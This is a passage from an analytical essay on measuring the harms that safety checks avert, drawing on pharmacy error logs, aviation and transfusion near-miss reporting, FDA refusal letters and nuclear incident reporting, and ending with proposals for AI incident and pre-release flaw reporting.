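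Researchers need fewer cases if they count a more common event, such as near misses. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as harms and also fall by half, about 430 cases in each group are enough. But the researchers then have to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer harms.

### Logging what a check caught

An interception log takes little work to keep, because staff write down each catch as it happens. The Dutch SURPASS checklist has a box for catches but doesn't record how serious they were. *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* does grade severity, for 384 queries that pharmacists raised about prescriptions. Nineteen concerned errors that could have killed the patient, 62 concerned serious errors, 106 significant ones and 25 minor ones. The other 172, almost 45 percent, involved no error.

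A pharmacy could truthfully advertise either 384 queries or 19 potentially lethal errors, so the severity grades matter. Catching those 19 errors didn't necessarily save 19 lives, since a nurse might have questioned the dose later or the patient might have survived it.

A second checker can reduce some of that uncertainty. Suppose two pharmacists read the same prescriptions without seeing each other's notes. The first catches 40 errors and the second catches 30, including 20 that the first also caught. The second pharmacist missed half of the first one's 40, so a later check of the same quality would have missed roughly half of them too. If the two work independently and all errors are equally easy to spot, there were about $40\times30/20=60$ errors in total, and both pharmacists missed about ten. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the true total is probably higher.

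### Near misses, in the air and on the railways

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the most admired system for reporting near misses, has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute its success largely to trust. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it handed the system to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The industry also helped design the system.

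A voluntary reporting system for aviation safety can't show how many crashes it prevented, or even whether flying is getting safer. People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in the system.

Trust is also hard to reproduce in another industry. American railways have a similar system, again run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

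A reporting scheme is more informative when people also know how many chances there were for things to go wrong. Britain's confidential scheme for reporting harm from blood transfusions began in 1996. *Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) haemovigilance and progress is improving transfusion safety* (Bolton-Maggs and Cohen, 2013) compares the scheme's reports with the 2.9 million blood components issued in 2012. It puts the risk of death at one in 322,580 components, or nine deaths, and the risk of major harm at one in 21,413, or about 135 cases. These rates cover only the harms that occurred despite the checks, but they let people compare one year with another.

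Near misses also aren't always caught by the check in question. *Bacterial screening of platelet donations in England, 2014–2023* counts a near miss when somebody notices that a pack of platelets looks abnormal and doesn't transfuse it. It is usually hospital staff who notice, after the pack has left the blood service, so the near miss is a success for them and possibly a failure of the laboratory screening.

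### Adding or removing a check by lot

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because the departments with the check and those without it differ only by chance. In the Norwegian surgical trial, randomization decided only the order in which specialties got the checklist, and all of them eventually got it. This design is easier to justify than one that permanently withholds the checklist from some specialties.

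A hospital that has already decided to drop a step could get better evidence about erosion by first dropping it in a randomly chosen half of its departments and comparing the two halves. This would be easy to organise, but one hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a change in serious harm. Trials that assign whole departments need even more patients than the formula gives, because patients in one department are treated by the same staff, with the same habits.

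A gentler method is to keep running the old check silently on a random sample of cases after cutting it. Staff record what it would have stopped and step in only if they see something grave. This works best for automated checks. Anthropic did something similar by accident when it searched 11 months of messages from contractors paid to rate a model, which its filters against biological weapons had never covered. These contractors aren't typical users, so the results are weak evidence of what the filters stop elsewhere, but they came from real traffic rather than guesswork.

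Blood services have compared infections before and after screening began, which is a weaker design because donor selection, hospital practice and reporting may also have changed between the two periods. The English platelet study, for example, compares infections from 2000 to 2010, before screening, with later ones.

### Comparing places with different rules

Comparisons between countries are persuasive when the harm is unusual and one country happens to delay approval, as with thalidomide. For more common harms, researchers need to compare many places and have a good measure of the harm.

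American data-breach laws come closer to this. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there didn't report them even when the thieves also took the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches. These are estimates of averted harm that nobody had to log. They depend on complaints rising and falling with actual theft, and on the states that changed their laws being otherwise similar to the rest.

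### Multiplying by a guess

Where nobody can run a comparison, analysts usually multiply the number of errors caught by the probability that each would have led to harm and by the cost of that harm. *The cost-saving effect and prevention of medication errors by clinical pharmacist intervention* uses this method for a hospital kidney unit. The number of errors caught comes from a log, but the probability is a judgement about what would have happened without the pharmacist.

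*Economic impact and clinical benefits of clinical pharmacy interventions* values the same 19,240 interventions in two ways, which shows how much that judgement matters.

| Patients | Main estimate | Alternative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Critically ill** | $8.15 million | $5.40 million |
| **Others** | $0.45 million | $0.95 million |
| **Total** | $8.60 million | $6.36 million |

The figure for less ill patients doubles, while the figure for the critically ill falls by a third. These changes partly offset each other, so the total falls by only about a quarter. A manager deciding which wards need a pharmacist would reach quite different conclusions from the two columns. The average of $447 per intervention is much less exact than it looks.

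*Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* concludes that pharmacists are good value, but also that the estimate needs Irish figures for what possible harms cost and a way to account for the severity of each one.

Printing both estimates, as EPA could have done for cleaner air, is a better answer to false precision than printing neither.

### Promising drugs that failed

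For drugs, the best evidence of averted harm comes from large trials. A company usually tests a drug on a few hundred patients in phase 2, then on 300 to 3,000 in a longer phase 3 trial. In 2017, the FDA responded to calls to approve promising drugs without waiting for phase 3 by publishing *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results*. It covers drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising results in phase 2 but disappointing ones in phase 3. Fourteen failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both. Two products increased the rate of the problem they were meant to prevent.

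Bitopertin, a schizophrenia drug, was one of the 14 that failed on effectiveness. In an eight-week trial of more than 320 patients, it reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25 percent compared with a placebo. The phase 3 trials followed more than 1,800 patients for at least a year, and two of the three found no benefit. Brivanib, a liver cancer drug, seemed to hold tumours steady in almost half the patients in small trials. In a trial of over 1,100 people, patients who took it lived a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months for those on the existing drug, and had more side effects.

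These cases are stronger than most claims of averted harm because patients took the drugs and researchers observed the outcomes. If the FDA had approved brivanib on the early results, many more people would have taken a worse-tolerated drug without living longer.

But the FDA picked the 22 cases "from a large pool of similar examples" to make a point. It didn't count the promising drugs that phase 3 confirmed while future patients waited for the trials to finish. If the 22 failures came from 44 promising products, phase 3 stopped half of them, but if they came from 440, it stopped only one in 20 and delayed the rest. BioPharma Dive pointed out that the collection appeared just as several critics of FDA standards were reportedly being considered to lead the agency. Like the figures on late reviews, the collection is one-sided, but it favors oversight.

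### The refusal letters

For years the FDA kept most of its refusal letters private, and companies described them as they liked. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the press releases gave only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons. When the FDA asked for a new trial, companies left out that request about 40 percent of the time.

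In July 2025 the FDA put online more than 200 letters declining to approve products that it later approved. Most were already public in less convenient places, as Eglovitch (2025) explains in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. A batch chosen this way makes every refusal look like a delay, because every drug in it eventually reached the market. A second batch that September was more revealing because it contained 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The agency also promised to publish future letters promptly.

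The FDA hasn't managed to publish its complete response letters steadily. It paused in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company that wanted more say over what the agency disclosed. In July it posted 14 more letters, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech (2026). In October it repeated its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Part of the difficulty is practical. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, said he had decided against publication because removing trade secrets from the letters would take too many staff.

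Europe's drug regulator usually publishes an assessment when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal for the FDA to copy parts of this practice, with a deadline for publication and a short, neutral summary of each refusal.

Refusal letters are drug regulation's closest equivalent to an interception log. Outsiders can read why the agency stopped a drug and judge whether the reason was good. The letters don't show whether the drug would have hurt anyone, and some readers will conclude that the agency held up a useful medicine over a factory inspection. That is a fair use of the letters, which give both sides a better basis for argument than the length of the delay.

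### When honesty looks like danger

People who have to record errors may prefer to hide them. A power station that has 20 safety incidents a year and reports half of them would have a better record than a safer station that has 12 and reports them all.

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, studied this problem at French nuclear plants, whose managers must report significant safety events. In their model, reporting an event costs the manager $a$, perhaps in repairs or lost pay. Hiding one risks a penalty, which comes to $P$ on average after allowing for the chance of an inspection. If the manager notices every event and an inspection is equally likely to uncover any share of them, the manager will report a share of

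$$1-\frac{a}{P}$$

If hiding an event costs four times as much as reporting it, the manager reports 75 percent of events. If the cost of reporting doubles, the share drops to 50 percent. A higher cost of reporting also makes managers more careful, so the count falls both because fewer events happen and because managers hide more of them. Nobody outside can tell the two effects apart.

Since 2006, French law has required a local commission to monitor each nuclear plant. The commissions' budgets range from about €4,000 to nearly €200,000 a year, and the richer ones can hire independent experts. Bizet and colleagues compared budgets with reports for 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. A plant that looks unsafe might attract a bigger budget, so they used only the changes in budget that followed mistakes in local governments' revenue forecasts. They conclude that an extra €2,000 a year leads to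 1 percent more reported events, though the figure is €1,000 in one of their models. Automatic shutdowns, which nobody can hide, didn't change significantly, and neither did the reactors' reliability. They interpret these results to mean that closer monitoring made managers more honest but didn't make the plants safer.

The result depends heavily on the method. In the raw figures, reactors with the best-funded commissions reported the fewest events, 10.6 a year compared with 13.5 for those with the smallest budgets. Emergency use of safety systems, which is also hard to hide, did fall as budgets rose. The study estimates that it fell by about an eighth of the average for each extra €1,000, which seems far too much for so little money. The study is decent evidence that monitoring affects what managers report, but weaker evidence that it leaves safety unchanged.

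Other industries have the same problem. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that exploited vague reporting rules. One denied a safety defect and later recalled cars for it. Wei and Heim also cite a survey of healthcare staff in which 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

### Too many catches

Catches, unlike accidents, make the people who log them look useful, so a safety team that has to defend its budget will want to log many of them. Suppose an hour of checking finds either ten missing signatures or one wrong dose. If every catch counts equally, the multitask model predicts that staff will look for missing signatures. They will also have less reason to fix the cause of the missing signatures, because they would then have fewer catches to log.

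Grading catches by severity helps, but it tempts people to inflate the grades instead of the count, so the grader should be someone who doesn't benefit from a high score. If the log has no minimum severity, minor entries can also bury the serious ones. Wei and Heim warn that an AI reporting system could fill up with ordinary complaints about the product.

There is little direct evidence on how much safety staff overstate what they catch. The near-perfect checklist figures from Ontario's hospitals are a warning that institutions may overstate their performance when they assess themselves.

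### Five ways to change the record

The simplest remedy is to report both sides, with delay and false alarms in one column and graded catches in the other. This works well when both columns come from the same comparison, as they did when Anthropic ran one model with and without its filters, but badly when an exact number of hours sits next to a guess about lives. Wei and Heim also point out that reporting systems rarely support both learning and accountability. People report freely when nobody will use the reports against them, so those reports are a poor basis for a public scorecard. A hospital may need a private log for its staff and a separate, audited figure for everyone else.

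One option, which follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weakening a reward that distorts the work, is to report neither the costs of oversight nor the harms it averts. This costs nothing and removes the temptation to game either figure. But some pressure for speed would remain, because companies would still know what the wait was costing them. Critics who think an agency is too slow would also lose figures they need, and if they are right, patients would be worse off.

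A third possibility is for outsiders to judge a sample of stops. If a procedure stops 1,000 cases a year, a panel could read 200 of them. If it found that 60 were justified, the true share would probably be between 24 and 36 percent, or 240 to 360 stops. That takes a few weeks of reading, compared with 94,000 patients. The panel should also read some cases that passed, without knowing which were which, so that it can't just agree with the original decision. If only five of the 1,000 stops averted something grave, there is about a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them, so the panel should read every stop that staff call grave and sample the rest. The panel would still be judging whether a stop was reasonable, which isn't quite the same as whether it averted a harm.

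To guard against hindsight, the reviewer can write down, before each decision, the chance that the case would do serious harm if it went ahead. If the reviewer passes 500 cases at 2 percent each, about ten should go wrong. If only one does, the reviewer exaggerates danger, and readers can discount the same reviewer's estimates for the cases that were stopped. When a problem is repaired, the reviewer can estimate the risk before and after. Forty repairs that each cut the risk from 3 percent to 0.5 percent avert one harm on average. Nobody can test a reviewer's estimates of very rare disasters this way, and the stopped cases may differ from the passed ones in ways that the reviewer judges badly.

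The last remedy is to require anyone who wants to shorten a check to first state in writing, with evidence, that the risk has fallen or that the part to be removed does nothing. This addresses erosion more directly than any count, because checks erode without anyone deciding that they should, and the rule forces people to decide. It also needs no estimate of lives saved. But officials could paste in the same sentence every time, as the Army Corps did when explaining its late reviews, and the rule wouldn't stop a tired nurse from ticking a box without asking the question. It also favours existing checks, so people who think those are excessive could reasonably ask for a matching rule that nobody may add a check without estimating the delay it would cause.

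The written finding and the outside panel look most promising, mainly because neither relies on safety staff to count their own successes. The finding would be more than a formality if it came with a plan to remove the check from half the sites first. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the five slows erosion.

### What an AI incident report leaves out

Most proposals for AI reporting cover harm that happens after release. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a system for reporting failures and harms that appear once people are using a model, because tests before release can't anticipate everything. That is a good reason to collect such reports, but they would mostly record what safety review missed.

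Wei and Heim go further and recommend collecting near misses, preferably without punishing those who report them. Even counting near misses would leave out most of what a safety review catches. Wei and Heim distinguish an incident, an event that did or could have caused harm, from an issue, a flaw in the system that hasn't yet led to an incident. If a tester finds a way around a model's filters before release and engineers fix it, the flaw is an issue, not an incident. To cover such fixes, a reporting system for AI would have to accept issues from developers as well as incidents. Reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation seem to accept both.

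Each entry would need to say who found the flaw and at what stage, how serious it was, what the company changed, and whether a later check would probably have caught it. The company would also have to say how much testing it did, since ten flaws found in a week of testing mean something different from ten found in a year. To be fair to critics of safety review, the same form should record any delay to the release and any harmless requests that the fix now blocks. California's incident rules could keep their exception for tests designed to provoke deception, as long as the findings went into this separate record.

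Unlike hospitals and drug regulators, AI companies can keep a copy of a model from before a fix and run it again. An outside evaluator could take a sample of the reported flaws, try the corresponding attacks on the old and new versions, and see whether each flaw was real and the fix worked. That would quickly expose exaggerated claims about flaws found and fixed, but it wouldn't show how many people would have used those flaws to do harm.

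Publication is harder because a detailed description of a way past a filter helps attackers. The public might see only counts by severity, while an outside body reads the details. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would trust such a body the way airlines trust NASA. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and a regulator that worked closely with them to win their trust might end up serving their interests. The evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of this checking now, since they can see flaws that never become public, but they would need permission to publish the totals.
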